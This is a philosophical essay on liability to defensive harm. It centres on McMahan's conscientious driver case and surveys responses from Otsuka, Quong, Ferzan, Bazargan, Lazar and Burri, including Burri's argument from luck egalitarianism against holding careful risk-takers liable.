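McMahan argued in 2005 that the conscientious driver is liable even though she does not intend to hurt anyone. His reason was that she chose to drive a heavy vehicle for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk that she would lose control of it and endanger innocent people. In *Killing in War* (2009) he repeated the argument and stressed that, although she cannot foresee that she will harm anyone, she knows that driving occasionally kills people.

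McMahan accepts that the pedestrian could have prevented the accident too, by staying at home. But the driver engaged in an activity that imposes risks on others. McMahan admits that this difference has comparatively little moral weight. It is decisive only because the harm cannot be divided. One of them will die, and he thinks it fair that the driver should bear the whole harm and not impose it on the pedestrian.

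McMahan accepts that the answer might change if the driver and the pedestrian could share the harm. Suppose the pedestrian could injure the driver without killing her, but would suffer a minor injury himself. McMahan thinks the pedestrian might then have to accept the injury, and might wrong the driver if he killed her instead. So her liability to be killed depends partly on what else the pedestrian can do. It also depends on how responsible she is compared with him, and a small difference can be decisive. Using a small difference to break a tie is reasonable, but it is more surprising that one could make someone lose her right to life, because rights are supposed to protect people from being killed over small differences.

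McMahan likens the culpability account to *fault liability* in the law of compensation, under which a person pays for the harm she causes only if she was at fault. He likens the responsibility account to *strict liability*, under which she pays even if she took every precaution. On the responsibility account, drivers accept responsibility for the consequences unless others contributed to the outcome through risky activities of their own.

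But McMahan acknowledges that the law does not treat the driver this way. If she had only injured the pedestrian, she would not have to pay, because strict liability does not apply to ordinary driving. He thinks the law would be more just if it did, but that lawmakers have other reasons not to extend it, such as the effects on people's behaviour. The comparison therefore clarifies his view but gives it little independent support, because a legal rule that does not make the driver pay for an injury is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that she should die.

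McMahan also has to avoid making too many people liable. A murderer's mother could have foreseen, when she had a child, a minute chance that he would kill someone, but she is obviously not liable to be killed to stop him. McMahan argues that her having a child does not cause her son's later actions in the way that transmits responsibility, though he does not try to specify which causal connections do.

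The case of the rigged phone led McMahan to abandon his earlier assumption that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is at least slightly responsible for it. He now relies on the difference between risky types of activity, such as driving, and harmless ones, such as phoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this is only a difference of degree, since someone could have rigged the phone just as a careful driver's car could fail, though a rigged phone is much less likely.

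Burri develops this worry into a dilemma, using a case of Thomson's in which a man comes home every evening at nine and switches on the light in his hall. One evening, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the switch causes a flash of lightning next door that kills his neighbour. If "foreseeable" means that the harm would come as no surprise, neither he nor the driver could foresee the harm they cause, but if it means only that the harm is conceivable, both of them could.

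A numerical threshold would not help much. Burri imagines an experienced owner who is walking a gentle dog and wants to know whether her chance of seriously hurting someone is more than one in a million per hour. She is very unlikely to have the data to tell. There may not even be a correct figure, because the answer depends on which other dog walkers we compare her with.

Burri's own solution is to count an activity as foreseeably risky if people may engage in it only when they take reasonably well-defined precautions. Drivers must be trained, slow down in bad weather and stay off the road when they are drunk or exhausted, whereas nobody has to take special care when switching on a light. She adds that agents are responsible only for the dangers that the precautions are meant to prevent, so a driver whose engine noise startles a heart patient and causes a heart attack is no more responsible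 than the man with the light switch.

Burri's definition gives McMahan the distinction he needs, and people can usually tell which of their activities call for care. But it also strengthens the case against his verdict, since the driver is responsible because driving requires precautions, and she took all of them.

### Shooting at someone and driving near someone

The sentence from Otsuka's 1994 article is about firing a gun at a person. Driving to the cinema is far less dangerous, so the sentence does not by itself show that the driver is liable. McMahan extended the claim to the driver. Burri cites Otsuka's 2016 chapter for the view that the driver meets the third condition of responsibility while the man with the light switch does not, and Otsuka has since said that he agrees with McMahan about the driver.

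The resident intends to kill the man in front of her, while the driver doesn't intend to kill anyone. Bazargan argues that choosing to kill someone is a much greater moral risk than driving. He concludes that the resident is more responsible than the driver and liable to more severe harm, and he builds his theory of partial liability from there.

The gap between the resident's and the driver's chances of killing an innocent person is hard to judge. The resident is very likely to hurt someone when she attacks, but he may not be innocent, whereas the driver is very unlikely to hurt anyone, though anyone she does hurt will probably be innocent. With strong enough evidence that the man at the door is not innocent, the resident's chance of killing an innocent person could be small too. It is presumably still larger than the driver's, since identifying a stranger in a doorway at night is much less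 reliable than a well-maintained car.

Jonathan Quong thinks the important difference between the driver and the resident is whether they treat someone as lacking a right he has, not the size of the risk they impose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the benefits of careful driving justify the practice despite its dangers, so people have no right that others refrain from it. The driver can therefore be allowed to drive without denying pedestrians any right they have. But the case for letting the resident attack assumes that the twin at her door has lost his right to life, which is false. Quong concludes that the resident is liable and the driver is not.

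Otsuka grants that this is a real moral difference but denies that it supports Quong's two verdicts. Quong holds that we have a right against a type of act only if we can reasonably demand that others refrain from it, and that we cannot reasonably demand that people give up careful driving. Otsuka replies that it would be at least as unreasonable to demand that the resident stand still while an apparent murderer kills her. By Quong's own standard, then, the twin had no right against her attack in those circumstances, so she does not violate his rights and Quong loses his reason for holding her liable.

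If Otsuka is right, Quong has to treat the resident and the driver alike. The argument leaves open whether both are liable, as Otsuka thinks, or neither is, as Ferzan thinks. McMahan reports that most people think the twin may kill the resident, which favours Otsuka's view. But the same people tend to be much less sure about the driver, so an argument for treating the two cases alike could also make them less confident that the twin may kill the resident.

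### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

A gambler could have declined the bet. Burri notes that on the same page of the 1994 article as the sentence about shooting, Otsuka mentioned a similar requirement for liability, that the agent had a reasonable alternative that did not impose a similar risk. According to Burri, Otsuka returned to this requirement on pages 63 to 65 of the 2016 chapter but did not settle it.

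Burri suggests that when an activity is permissible, an alternative to it is reasonable only if it would not leave the agent significantly worse off. The driver had a reasonable alternative, since she could have stayed at home that evening. The resident apparently had none, because as far as she could tell, she would be murdered if she didn't attack.

Applied strictly, then, the requirement would leave the driver liable but not the resident. Few people would accept this, because the resident's liability seems much clearer than the driver's. The strict requirement would also undermine Otsuka's argument in the case where that argument is most persuasive. He could avoid this with a weaker standard, on which holding back counts as an alternative even when it looks suicidal. But that would strain the comparison with an investor who freely buys shares, which was supposed to explain why the resident's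 loss is not unfair.

A variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the difficulty worse. The escaped man is a notorious killer of children, and the resident has a child in the house. Parents plausibly have a duty to defend their children against murderers, so given her evidence she *must* attack, and calling that a gamble is odd. Lars Christie and Victor Tadros both object that the responsibility account is least convincing when an agent's evidence requires her to use force. Quong disagrees and thinks she can still be liable. The twin, after all, has just as much reason to defend himself when his attacker is a parent.

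Driving raises the same question in a milder form when the driver has an important reason to be on the road. McMahan considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident. He admits that her reason for driving seems to matter, since people want ambulances to come despite the risk. But he cannot find a point at which a reason becomes good enough to protect a driver from liability. A parent taking a child to the doctor, an owner taking a sick dog to the vet and a philosopher on his way to give a paper all fall between the ambulance driver and someone driving to the cinema. He adds that neither the ambulance driver's action nor the cinema-goer's is justified given the facts, because each will kill a pedestrian.

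The lack of a sharp boundary is only weak evidence that reasons are irrelevant, since many distinctions that matter have vague edges. Otsuka has suggested that one might distinguish the ambulance driver by her role rather than by how good her reason was. This would avoid ranking everyone's errands, but it would not distinguish the parent on the way to the doctor.

Otsuka does not settle whether an agent must have had a reasonable alternative to lose her right to life, which leaves room for a more protective view. Someone could accept all his arguments about the falling person and his three conditions of responsibility, and add that an agent keeps her right to life if she could not reasonably have avoided imposing the risk. Otsuka has not added this condition. In the chapter where he discusses it, he also reaffirms that you may kill a blameless person who is responsible for threatening you,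 and he has continued to defend that claim. The condition would not protect the conscientious driver anyway, because she could have skipped the film. Philosophers who want to protect her have to argue that driving carefully was enough for her to keep her right to life.

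## The argument that agents who took due care should be protected too

The case for protecting the conscientious driver can begin with Otsuka's own conclusion about the falling person:

1. Nobody may kill a non-responsible threat to save one other life.
2. An agent who acted permissibly on her evidence and took due care differs from a non-responsible threat only in having chosen an activity that carried a tiny risk.
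3. That difference is too slight to remove her right not to be killed.
4. So nobody may kill her to save one other life either, unless she was much more than minimally responsible.

Otsuka accepts the first step but rejects the third, so he does not accept the conclusion. Thomson and Frowe think that you may kill the falling person, so they reject the first step, and the argument gives them no reason to spare the driver. The third step resembles an objection by Seth Lazar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar thinks that doing something foreseeably risky and then having bizarre bad luck does not matter enough to defeat the constraint on killing. Kimberly Ferzan and David Rodin deny that the driver is liable without comparing her with the falling person. They argue that she did everything she was morally required to do.

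McMahan agrees that the difference in step two is small, but he thinks it is enough to decide which of two people should die when one of them must. Earlier in his career he defended a view close to step four.

### McMahan's change of mind

In his 1994 article, McMahan put all blameless attackers in one group, whether or not they were responsible. His "innocent attacker" could be someone under hypnosis, someone who causes an accident without negligence, or the lawman Eliot Ness attacking Al Capone's identical twin by mistake. McMahan argued that justice favours the victim of a culpable attacker, because the harm from wrongdoing should fall on the wrongdoer. This reasoning does not apply when the attacker is innocent, so he looked for another reason to favour the victim.

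A variant of his case of the two trapped miners gave one reason to doubt that he would find it. In this variant, the miner with the oxygen tank caused the collapse by accident, without malice, recklessness or negligence. Most people would condemn killing him for his tank. But this miner differs from an innocent attacker only in that his harmful action is over, while the attacker's is still going on. McMahan thought this difference far too slight to explain why you may kill the attacker but not the miner.

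In 2018 McMahan described his 1994 article as a defence of the view that killing innocent attackers is normally wrong, but the article is more hesitant. He considered the idea that a victim who kills an innocent attacker acts wrongly but has an excuse, and called it "a significant surrender". It would also push us towards pacifism, since many soldiers on the unjust side of a war fight because others have deceived or coerced them. He then asked whether the permission to kill innocent attackers might be a useful social convention, and found problems with that too. He ended by saying that it is tempting to conclude from the case that common-sense morality is partly incoherent. The article therefore gives step four less support than his later description suggests.

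By 2005 McMahan had decided that a person can be liable without being culpable. He observed that many people would reject the culpability account simply because it implies that no blameless threat is liable. He could not rely on their judgement, because most of them also think you may kill the falling person, and he disagrees, so he used the driver as his counterexample.

In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan extended the point to anyone who permissibly takes a small risk with other people's lives and is unlucky. He called the culpability account "excessively restrictive" because it protects such people, and added that he had mistakenly defended that account while Otsuka was rightly defending the responsibility account.

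This change of mind has an awkward consequence in the miner's case. Suppose he took every precaution when he set off the charge that caused the collapse. He knew that blasting is dangerous and chose to do it, so the responsibility account seems to make him liable to lose his tank and his life. Yet many people who would condemn killing him after a pure accident would probably condemn it here too. The case helps a defender of step three because no attack is in progress to sway our judgement. But it is an imperfect test because the tank belongs to the miner, and we may be objecting partly to the theft.

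### Ferzan's culpability account

Anyone who accepts step three has to say how much responsibility is enough. Ferzan (2012) argues in *Culpable Aggression* that the person must be culpable, and describes two kinds of aggressor whom defensive force does not wrong. The first intends to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will succeed unless the defender kills him. The second purposefully, knowingly or recklessly behaves in a way that he is aware may make the defender believe he is the first kind, also without justification or excuse. A prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger could be an aggressor of the second kind. The driver is neither kind, and neither is the resident, who has an excuse.

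McMahan (2005) had already examined an earlier version of the account in *Self-Defense and Culpability*. As he explains it, Ferzan thinks you may use defensive force only if the other person really is culpable. If she is, your beliefs determine how much force you may use, even if they are mistaken. Suppose a woman loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. The man may kill her even if the chamber turns out to be empty. She forced him to guess, so she should bear the consequences if he guesses wrong.

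McMahan then changes the story so that a villain has convinced the woman that she is helping with a psychology experiment, that the bullet is a blank and that the man is only pretending to be terrified. The man's evidence is the same as before, but the woman is no longer culpable, so on Ferzan's account he is not justified in killing her. McMahan objects that the law cannot give the man different guidance in the two cases, because he has no way of knowing which one he is in.

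This is a fair objection to Ferzan's hope that her account could guide the law, but it gives no reason to prefer McMahan's. McMahan holds that the mistaken resident may attack the murderer but, given the facts, not the twin, even though she cannot tell them apart. On any account that bases liability on facts about the other person, some defenders will act wrongly because of mistakes they could not have avoided.

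McMahan's other objection is that Ferzan has to say what a person must be culpable *for* in order to be liable. If the woman with the revolver is liable when the chamber is empty, liability no longer requires a real threat. He imagines that you have secretly replaced an enemy's bullets with blanks. The enemy attacks you just as an unconnected sniper takes aim at you from a basement window. You can survive only by shooting your harmless enemy so that his body blocks the window. Ferzan's account seems to allow this, and some people will welcome the result. But Ferzan then has to explain why other kinds of culpability don't also make a person liable. A passing motorist who is lying to his wife on the phone is culpable for something too, and you may not shoot him to make the road slightly safer for yourself.

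These cases count against the claim that culpability is *sufficient* for liability. But someone who wants to protect the driver need only claim that culpability is *necessary*, and can add that liability also requires a real threat.

A more serious difficulty is that fault also comes in small amounts. If a driver has her brakes checked a week late and the delay causes an accident, she is negligent, but only slightly more at fault than the conscientious driver. If a tiny difference in responsibility cannot remove someone's right to life, it is hard to see how a tiny fault could. Ferzan's 2012 conditions avoid this result because they mention recklessness but not negligence. But some reckless acts are only slightly worse than careful ones, so step three seems to support a requirement of *serious* fault.

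Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, builds something like this into a principle he calls "fault forfeits first". It says that if someone must die, and one person is significantly at fault for the situation and significantly more so than anyone else, it is morally preferable that she die. As evidence, he argues that you may kill a whole army of villainous attackers to save your life, but you may not kill many innocent attackers, even if you may kill one. This is good evidence that fault makes a large difference to what you may do. It does not show that a blameless person can never be liable, since blameless people might be liable but with a much lower limit on how many of them you may kill.

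The principle does not cover cases where nobody is at fault. Arneson thinks that morality then favours neither party and that ideally they should toss a coin. On this view the pedestrian may not blow up the car without giving the driver a fair chance to survive, but he need not simply let it hit him, as he would have to if the driver kept her right to life and he had no other justification for killing her.

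The culpability account also protects a slightly different group of people than the four-step argument does. Bazargan describes a druggist whose patient is dying of a disease that only one herb might cure. The herb is as likely to cure her as to kill her in agony, and giving it is the sensible thing to do. The druggist gives it because he hopes it will kill her. His act is permissible on the evidence, but he is culpable. Conversely, a person under extreme duress may act wrongly on her evidence and still not be blameworthy. Taking due care therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is blameless, and a defender of the four-step argument would presumably want to require that the agent also acted for decent reasons.

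### The parent who thinks she must shoot

Christie and Tadros find the responsibility account least convincing when an agent's evidence requires her to use force, as it does for the parent who mistakes the harmless twin for a killer of children. Her case makes step three more plausible but does not fit step two. She is deliberately shooting at a man, not choosing an activity with a tiny risk, and the chance that he is innocent may be considerable. Like the falling person, she had no acceptable way to avoid posing the threat. The driver imposed very little risk but could have stayed at home.

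A defender of the four-step argument therefore has to decide what lets a careful agent keep her right to life. If it is that the risk was small, the driver keeps her right and the parent may lose hers, even though the parent had less choice. If it is that the agent had no acceptable alternative, the parent keeps her right and the driver doesn't. If it is blamelessness, both keep their rights. But then the harmless man at the door may not kill the parent to save himself, unless he has some justification other than her liability, and few people will accept that he must let her shoot him.

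Quong still holds the parent liable. He bases her liability on her mistake about the man's rights, not on a gamble, so on his view it does not matter whether she could have held back. This gives proper weight to the rights of the man at the door, which cannot depend on what a stranger owes her child. But she does not necessarily lose her right to life because he keeps his. A critic can say that the case is a tragedy because both of them keep their rights.

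### The cabin and the cost of breaking in

Ferzan and Rodin argue more directly that the driver is not liable. Ferzan says that the driver behaves admirably, and Rodin is "intuitively uncomfortable" with holding her liable because she had met all her obligations to minimise the risk. Bazargan, who quotes them both, spells out their reasoning. When we decided that people may drive, we had already taken into account that careful drivers sometimes kill someone. If we then hold a driver liable because the accident has happened, we seem to treat her unfairly, since she did what we told her she could do.

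Bazargan replies with the case of a walker who is seriously injured in a remote place. The only cabin nearby is empty, so he breaks a window to get in, bandages his wounds with the owner's supplies and calls for help. He acts permissibly both on his evidence and given the facts. Yet he owes the owner for the window and the bandages, and under the common law he can be made to pay. Lawyers call his defence *private necessity*. Bazargan admits that it may be unfair to make the walker pay when he did nothing wrong, but thinks it would be more unfair to make the owner bear the cost.

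The case shows that a person can meet every obligation and still be liable for the damage they cause. But the walker is liable only to pay money, which doesn't show that the driver is liable to be killed by the pedestrian.

The walker in the cabin case owes the owner compensation, but if the owner had been at home, he would not have been permitted to attack the walker to protect his bandages. McMahan made the general point in 1994 with an example from Jules Coleman, in which a diabetic takes someone else's spare insulin to avoid falling into a coma. The diabetic must compensate the owner, but the owner would have been wrong to stop him. So a duty to compensate afterwards does not imply that the victim was entitled to prevent the harm.

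Bazargan accepts this and offers an explanation. Stopping the walker would prevent him from doing something that is permissible given the facts, and he would die as a result. Stopping the driver would only prevent her from killing someone, which is not permissible given the facts. So the reason nobody may use force against the walker does not apply to her. This answers one objection to holding the driver liable but gives no reason to do so, and Bazargan says he has not shown that she is liable.

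Ferzan could reply that only defensive harm requires culpability, because it usually injures someone's body, while compensation usually takes money. Bazargan answers that paying compensation can also damage a person's health. Suppose someone negligently injures both himself and an innocent person, and both need expensive operations. A court might make him pay for the other person's surgery even though he could then no longer afford his own. But this man's negligence puts him at fault. To answer Ferzan, Bazargan needs a defendant who took every precaution, and it is far less obvious that a court should take the money such a defendant needs for his own operation.

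It is also unclear whether the walker owes compensation because he chose to break into the cabin or because he benefited from doing so. McMahan's later version of the insulin case separates the choice from the benefit. A passer-by finds a diabetic unconscious in the street and breaks into a house to get insulin for him. McMahan thinks that the diabetic should compensate the owner, because he benefited, and that the passer-by owes nothing. If that is right, the walker's debt may have more to do with his gain than with his choice to break in. The driver gains nothing by hitting the pedestrian, although she was driving because she wanted to see the film.

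Like McMahan, Bazargan has to explain why the law would not make the careful driver pay for a pedestrian's injuries. His explanation is that driving is supposed to benefit everyone, including pedestrians. The law is stricter with people who keep venomous snakes or transport volatile materials, and he thinks that someone who carefully sets off legal fireworks might have to pay if a stray rocket hit a passer-by in the eye. He may be right about the law, but if the general benefits of driving are a good reason not to make the driver pay for a pedestrian's broken leg, they are at least as good a reason not to make her liable to be killed.

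Rodin gives a further reason to treat the two kinds of liability differently. People defending themselves have to act quickly, with poor information and a stake in the outcome, whereas a court can work out afterwards who is liable for what. This is a reason to wait for compensation when compensation is possible. It gives the pedestrian no reason to wait, since nobody can compensate the dead, but it does suggest that he should be slow to conclude that the driver has lost her rights.

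Bazargan agrees that the driver's responsibility is too slight to make her liable to be *killed*, so he does not use the cabin to argue against step three. He thinks she is liable to a lesser injury, and that the pedestrian may kill her on a further ground. His reply therefore answers Ferzan and Rodin, who deny that she is liable to anything, but it does not answer Lazar's objection.

### The tactical bombers

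Bazargan's explanation of the cabin relies on the difference between an act that is permissible on the evidence and one that is permissible given the facts. McMahan's case of the *tactical bombers* shows how much this difference can matter. Five airmen fighting in a just war are about to bomb a military target. The raid will save 100 civilians, and nothing else can save any of them. It will also throw debris across the border of a neutral country and kill the five inhabitants of a village. Everyone involved knows all this, and the villagers have an anti-aircraft gun.

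The airmen have a lesser-evil justification that holds given the facts, not only given their evidence. The villagers have done nothing to lose their rights. In 1994 and 2005 McMahan thought that the villagers were permitted to shoot down the plane. He has since concluded that the balance of reasons is against it, though he does not claim to have decisive arguments. His main claim is that people who are morally justified given the facts do not become liable to defensive harm. If the airmen were liable, even the enemy soldiers whose crimes had made the raid necessary would not wrong them by killing them to protect the villagers, which McMahan finds very hard to believe.

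For McMahan, the 100 civilians are only part of the reason the villagers may not kill the crew. He thinks the villagers would probably be permitted to save themselves by jamming the bomb doors by remote control, as long as this harmed nobody else, even though the civilians would then die. On his view, the villagers may stop the raid, but not by killing the crew, because the crew still have their right to life.

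It looks strange that, on McMahan's view, the airmen keep their right to life even though they know they will kill five innocent people, while the driver loses hers even though she has every reason to think she will kill nobody. McMahan can answer that the raid does in fact achieve enough to justify the deaths it causes, whereas a trip to the cinema could not justify killing a pedestrian.

Suppose that the 100 civilians had fled the day before and that the airmen could not have found out. The airmen's evidence, aims and care are unchanged, but the raid will now kill five villagers for nothing. McMahan's view implies that the airmen are no longer justified given the facts and, since they know how dangerous bombing is, that they are liable. Anyone who thinks that due care protects an agent will find it hard to accept that the airmen's right to life depends on an evacuation they could not have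 known about. But it is also hard to accept that the villagers must let themselves be killed because the airmen had good evidence.

Even if McMahan is right about both raids, the driver's lack of a justification does not explain why she is liable. The man with the rigged phone lacks one too, and McMahan does not hold him liable. A justification in the facts would have protected the driver, but without one, the case for holding her liable depends entirely on her having chosen a risky activity.

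## Whether choosing a small risk makes it fair to bear the loss

On the responsibility account, the conscientious driver is liable because she chose a risky activity. This explanation succeeds only if she could foresee the danger in a way that the man with the rigged phone could not, and if her choice makes it fair that she die so that the pedestrian can live. Burri thinks defenders of the account can establish the first condition but, in a world like ours, not the second.

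### What the driver can foresee

The rigged phone is an awkward comparison because a villain has tampered with it, and readers may be reacting to him. Burri prefers Thomson's example of a man who flips a light switch and, purely by coincidence, kills his neighbour. The man and the driver are each about to kill someone by doing something ordinary, and neither has any evidence that it is more dangerous than usual.

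Burri's dilemma was that the harm would have surprised both the driver and the man with the switch, though both could have conceived of it. Courts use something like the first, stricter sense of "foreseeable" in negligence cases, where a defendant normally pays only if one could expect his carelessness to cause that type of harm to that type of person. If either the driver or the man with the switch had had reason to expect the harm, that person would have had a duty to give up a small benefit to avoid it. Foreseeability in this sense therefore closely matches fault, so a responsibility account that adopted it would give much the same results as the culpability account.

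The looser sense requires only that the agent could conceive of the harm, so both of them are responsible in that sense. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a kind of responsibility for whatever our voluntary acts bring about, because those outcomes help make us who we are. Burri thinks this kind of responsibility is far too weak to make anyone liable to be killed. Honoré himself held that an apology to the injured party would often be enough if the person's conduct was not socially undesirable.

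Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, complains that McMahan's condition is weak and somewhat vague, since it excuses an agent only if he could not have known that his act risked contributing to the threat. Lazar imagines a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon to a man who has lost his job. The man uses it to attack his former boss. Nobody can blame the gunsmith for failing to predict this, but she knew that customers sometimes misuse guns. As Lazar reads McMahan, she is responsible, and the boss could permissibly use her as a shield if nothing else would save him. The example is harsher than it needs to be, because using a person is worse than removing her as an obstacle. But it is still hard to accept that the boss may shoot her merely because she is standing in his line of fire.

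Burri treats the strict and loose senses as parts of a single scale, running from outcomes an agent reasonably considers certain to those she reasonably considers impossible. This fits the worry that the driver and the man with the phone differ only in degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on McMahan's view, a small difference in foreseeability then decides whether someone may be killed. One could accept that and look for a cut-off, so that a person is responsible only if her activity carries more than a certain chance of harm.

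The owner of the gentle dog could not tell how risky her walks were, and her case shows why a cut-off would not help. Responsibility is supposed to depend on what people choose. If careful people usually cannot tell whether the risk of an activity is above the cut-off, they cannot knowingly choose a risky activity.

There may be no correct figure for her to find, because the most useful way to define a risk without relying on anyone's beliefs is as a frequency:

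risk per hour = harmful incidents ÷ hours of dog-walking, within a group of similar cases

The accident rate depends on which cases count as similar. It may be different for experienced owners who walked gentle dogs in 2018 than for those who did so at any time between 2008 and 2018. The owner belongs to both groups, and nothing makes either the right one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Burri considers calculating the rate for every plausible group and counting the activity as risky if enough of the rates are above the cut-off. That would make the answer less arbitrary, but the owner would need even more statistics that she does not have.

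Bazargan faces a related difficulty. He holds people responsible only for risks that are not negligible but, as he notes, the size of a risk depends on how we describe it. The chance that driving will kill someone is not negligible, but the chance that a careful driver in a well-maintained car will kill a child in a front yard because of an unforeseen mechanical failure is negligible. He replies that this narrow description leaves out the many other ways careful driving can kill people. This seems right, but he sets aside how to choose the proper description, and without an answer we cannot say which risks are negligible.

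### Precautions instead of probabilities

Burri defines a risky activity without setting a numerical level of risk, as one that people may engage in only if they take certain precautions. These duties of care develop as people learn what is dangerous. We might learn that experimenting with chemicals is dangerous by noticing that people who do it often set their backyards on fire, or by understanding the reactions and how fires spread. Burri thinks that such an activity remains permissible only if it contributes to a flourishing life and we can manage its dangers by requiring precautions. Because the precautions reduce the danger without removing it, anyone who has to take them has a reason, perhaps a very weak one, to do something else.

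This avoids both problems with a cut-off. To call an activity dangerous is to describe what tends to happen when people in general do it, so we need not calculate the risk that a particular owner imposes with a particular dog. A person can also usually tell whether she has a duty of care, because she would be at fault for neglecting it.

Under this definition, people are not responsible for harm from dangers that nobody has discovered. Burri imagines that breathing in someone else's bad breath causes lung cancer, although there is no medical evidence for it yet. Talking close to someone would then be dangerous, but the speaker would not be responsible for the cancer, because no reasonable person would see a need for precautions.

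What counts as risky can also change. If the man with the phone knew that terrorists nearby were using phones to set off bombs, making a call would be wrong even on his evidence. In an intermediate case, rigged phones are common enough that everybody has to check before calling. Someone who checked properly and was unlucky would then be in the same position as the driver. Bazargan considers a caller who would have learned of the danger if she had read that day's newspaper. He thinks she is responsible only if the paper was known for regularly warning its readers about such dangers. Only in that case did she neglect a precaution by not reading it.

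Burri's definition groups some very mild activities with driving. People who walk dogs have to keep them under control, so walking even the gentlest dog counts as risky. If the dog bolts for the first time in its life and is about to cause a fatal accident, its owner is responsible in the same sense as the driver. The definition identifies who is responsible, but it gives no reason to think that this responsibility is serious enough to make someone liable to be killed.

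### Gambles and who pays for them

Kerah Gordon-Solmon offers such a reason in *What Makes a Person Liable to Defensive Harm?* (2018), which Burri counts among the central defences of the responsibility account. She appeals to "distributive fairness". As Burri sets out the argument, someone has to suffer a fixed amount of harm, and it is fairer for the driver to suffer harm connected with her own voluntary act than for the pedestrian to suffer harm connected with someone else's. The driver could have decided not to drive, so she cannot reasonably demand that another person bear the harm when the risk materialises. The man with the light switch took no such risk, so fairness gives no reason to move the harm from his neighbour to him.

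The argument borrows from *luck egalitarianism*, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck, but not necessarily unjust if they are worse off because of their own choices. The driver might protest that she was unlucky too, since hardly any careful trips end like this one. Defenders answer, with Dworkin, that she had bad option luck, the result of a gamble she chose to take, rather than bad brute luck, so justice need not correct it. They argue that people who are responsible for their own lives should be able to take gambles, and that society would in effect remove this option if it always compensated the losers at the winners' expense.

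This reasoning applies most easily to people who gamble with their own money. If an investor's shares collapse, the loss is already hers, and the only question is whether others should compensate her. The driver, however, has risked someone else's life, and the pedestrian will suffer the loss unless somebody intervenes. Defenders of the account therefore need to show that we may shift the loss to the driver, not just that she has no claim to be rescued from it.

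Burri argues that even the simpler point depends on what else the driver could have done. In her fuller version of McMahan's story, the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes driving because of the danger, thinks twice before leaving home and takes every care on the road. The pedestrian has no disability, loves walking and cycling, and has never needed a licence. The car makes the driver about as well off as he is, and without it she would be much worse off. It no longer seems fair to say that she must bear the loss because she took a gamble, since she would gladly have chosen something safer if she could have had a comparable life without driving.

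The mistaken resident had even less choice, which supports Ferzan's point that she was taking a gamble whether or not she attacked. Burri's test of a reasonable alternative is much stricter for people who act impermissibly, because every permissible alternative counts as reasonable for them, however unpleasant. We can therefore always reasonably expect a murderer to refrain, but we can't always expect this of the resident, who acts permissibly on her evidence.

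Bazargan replies that the resident gambles with another person's life for her own benefit. This reason differs from Dworkin's because it would apply even if she had no tolerable alternative. It applies less well to the parent who shoots to protect her child, since the parent is not acting for her own benefit. So option luck gives the weakest support to the responsibility account's verdict on the resident, which is the verdict most people find convincing.

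### A society in which everyone drives

Burri next removes these inequalities by imagining a society whose members all have the same abilities, preferences and options. They could take public transport, which is safe, but driving is slightly more convenient. Everyone knows that drivers are expected to bear the losses from any accidents they cause, and everyone decides to drive about the same amount. One evening a careful driver's car veers towards a pedestrian.

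Burri thinks it would be unconvincing for the pedestrian to argue that the driver ought to die because she took an avoidable gamble, and that it would be worse for him to lose his life through her gamble. The pedestrian drives as much as she does, for the same reasons, and would have made the same choice that evening. The only difference between them is that her trip has gone wrong. If that is enough to make her bear the loss, we could say the same of the man with the light switch, whose ordinary act also happened to go wrong.

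She compares them with two investors who do the same amount of research and put part of their savings into shares. One makes a profit and the other a loss. Efficiency may be a reason to leave the result alone, but the investors made the same choices, so holding people responsible for their choices gives no reason to prefer this result to the reverse. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* similarly objects that the law of compensation allows luck to produce unequal liability for similar wrongs. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that when people impose risks on one another *reciprocally*, in roughly equal measure, the law should make them pay only for negligence.

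A defender of the responsibility account could answer that the driver is responsible for this accident because of this trip, and that other people's habits are irrelevant. If two friends play roulette every week, the one who loses on Friday cannot ask the other to share the loss because the other often plays too. But that is because each player risks his own money. In Burri's society, the drivers risk one another's lives, and each lives with the danger from everyone else as part of an arrangement that benefits them all. The pedestrian takes part in that arrangement as much as the driver does, and it is hard to see why he should be able to disclaim his part when the danger reaches him.

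The objection is weaker when the victim does not drive. In Bazargan's version of the case, the car is heading for a child playing in her parents' front yard. The child has never imposed this risk on anybody, although she may benefit from being driven about. If reciprocity protected the driver, the driver would keep her right to life against an adult with a car and perhaps lose it against a child. Anyone who uses reciprocal risk to settle liability therefore has to accept something close to the view that a victim may defend himself only if he doesn't own a car, which few people believe.

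Burri's most damaging argument does not depend on everyone being the same. Suppose that some people drive a lot, some rarely and some never, and that we can choose between two sets of rules:

- Drivers bear all the costs of driving, including the costs of accidents that careful driving causes.
- The costs of careful driving fall on whoever happens to suffer them.

Driving is a slightly worse gamble under the first rule, and walking is a slightly worse one under the second. Suppose also that under either rule people have equally good opportunities overall, know the risks and can avoid them. Luck egalitarianism then gives no reason to prefer either rule. It requires people to live with the consequences of their choices, but it does not determine what those consequences should be. Burri takes this point from Serena Olsaretti, who argues that deciding which consequences to attach to which choices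 requires moral convictions that do not come from the value of responsibility.

Making pedestrians bear the loss from other people's driving may seem outrageous, as if drivers could injure them at will. Burri replies that the second rule permits only careful driving. Even careful driving will occasionally endanger somebody, and the rules have to determine who bears the loss.

She concludes that holding people responsible for their choices supports the liability of those who take permissible risks if and only if five conditions hold:

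1. Everyone in the society has substantively equal opportunities.
2. The agents can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
3. Everyone knows that people who impose risks are expected to bear any unjustified harm that they threaten.
4. Some moral reason other than the value of responsibility favours this arrangement.
5. People differ enough that the risks they impose are not reciprocal.

In her view these conditions do not generally hold in our world, for driving or for other risky activities that we permissibly engage in.

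Some of these conditions pose a greater problem for the responsibility account than others. A defender might dispute the third, since a murderer loses his right to life even if he does not know that murderers lose it. But a murderer could know that he ought not to attack anyone. The careful driver had no such warning, and few people who drive to the cinema think they are risking their right to life.

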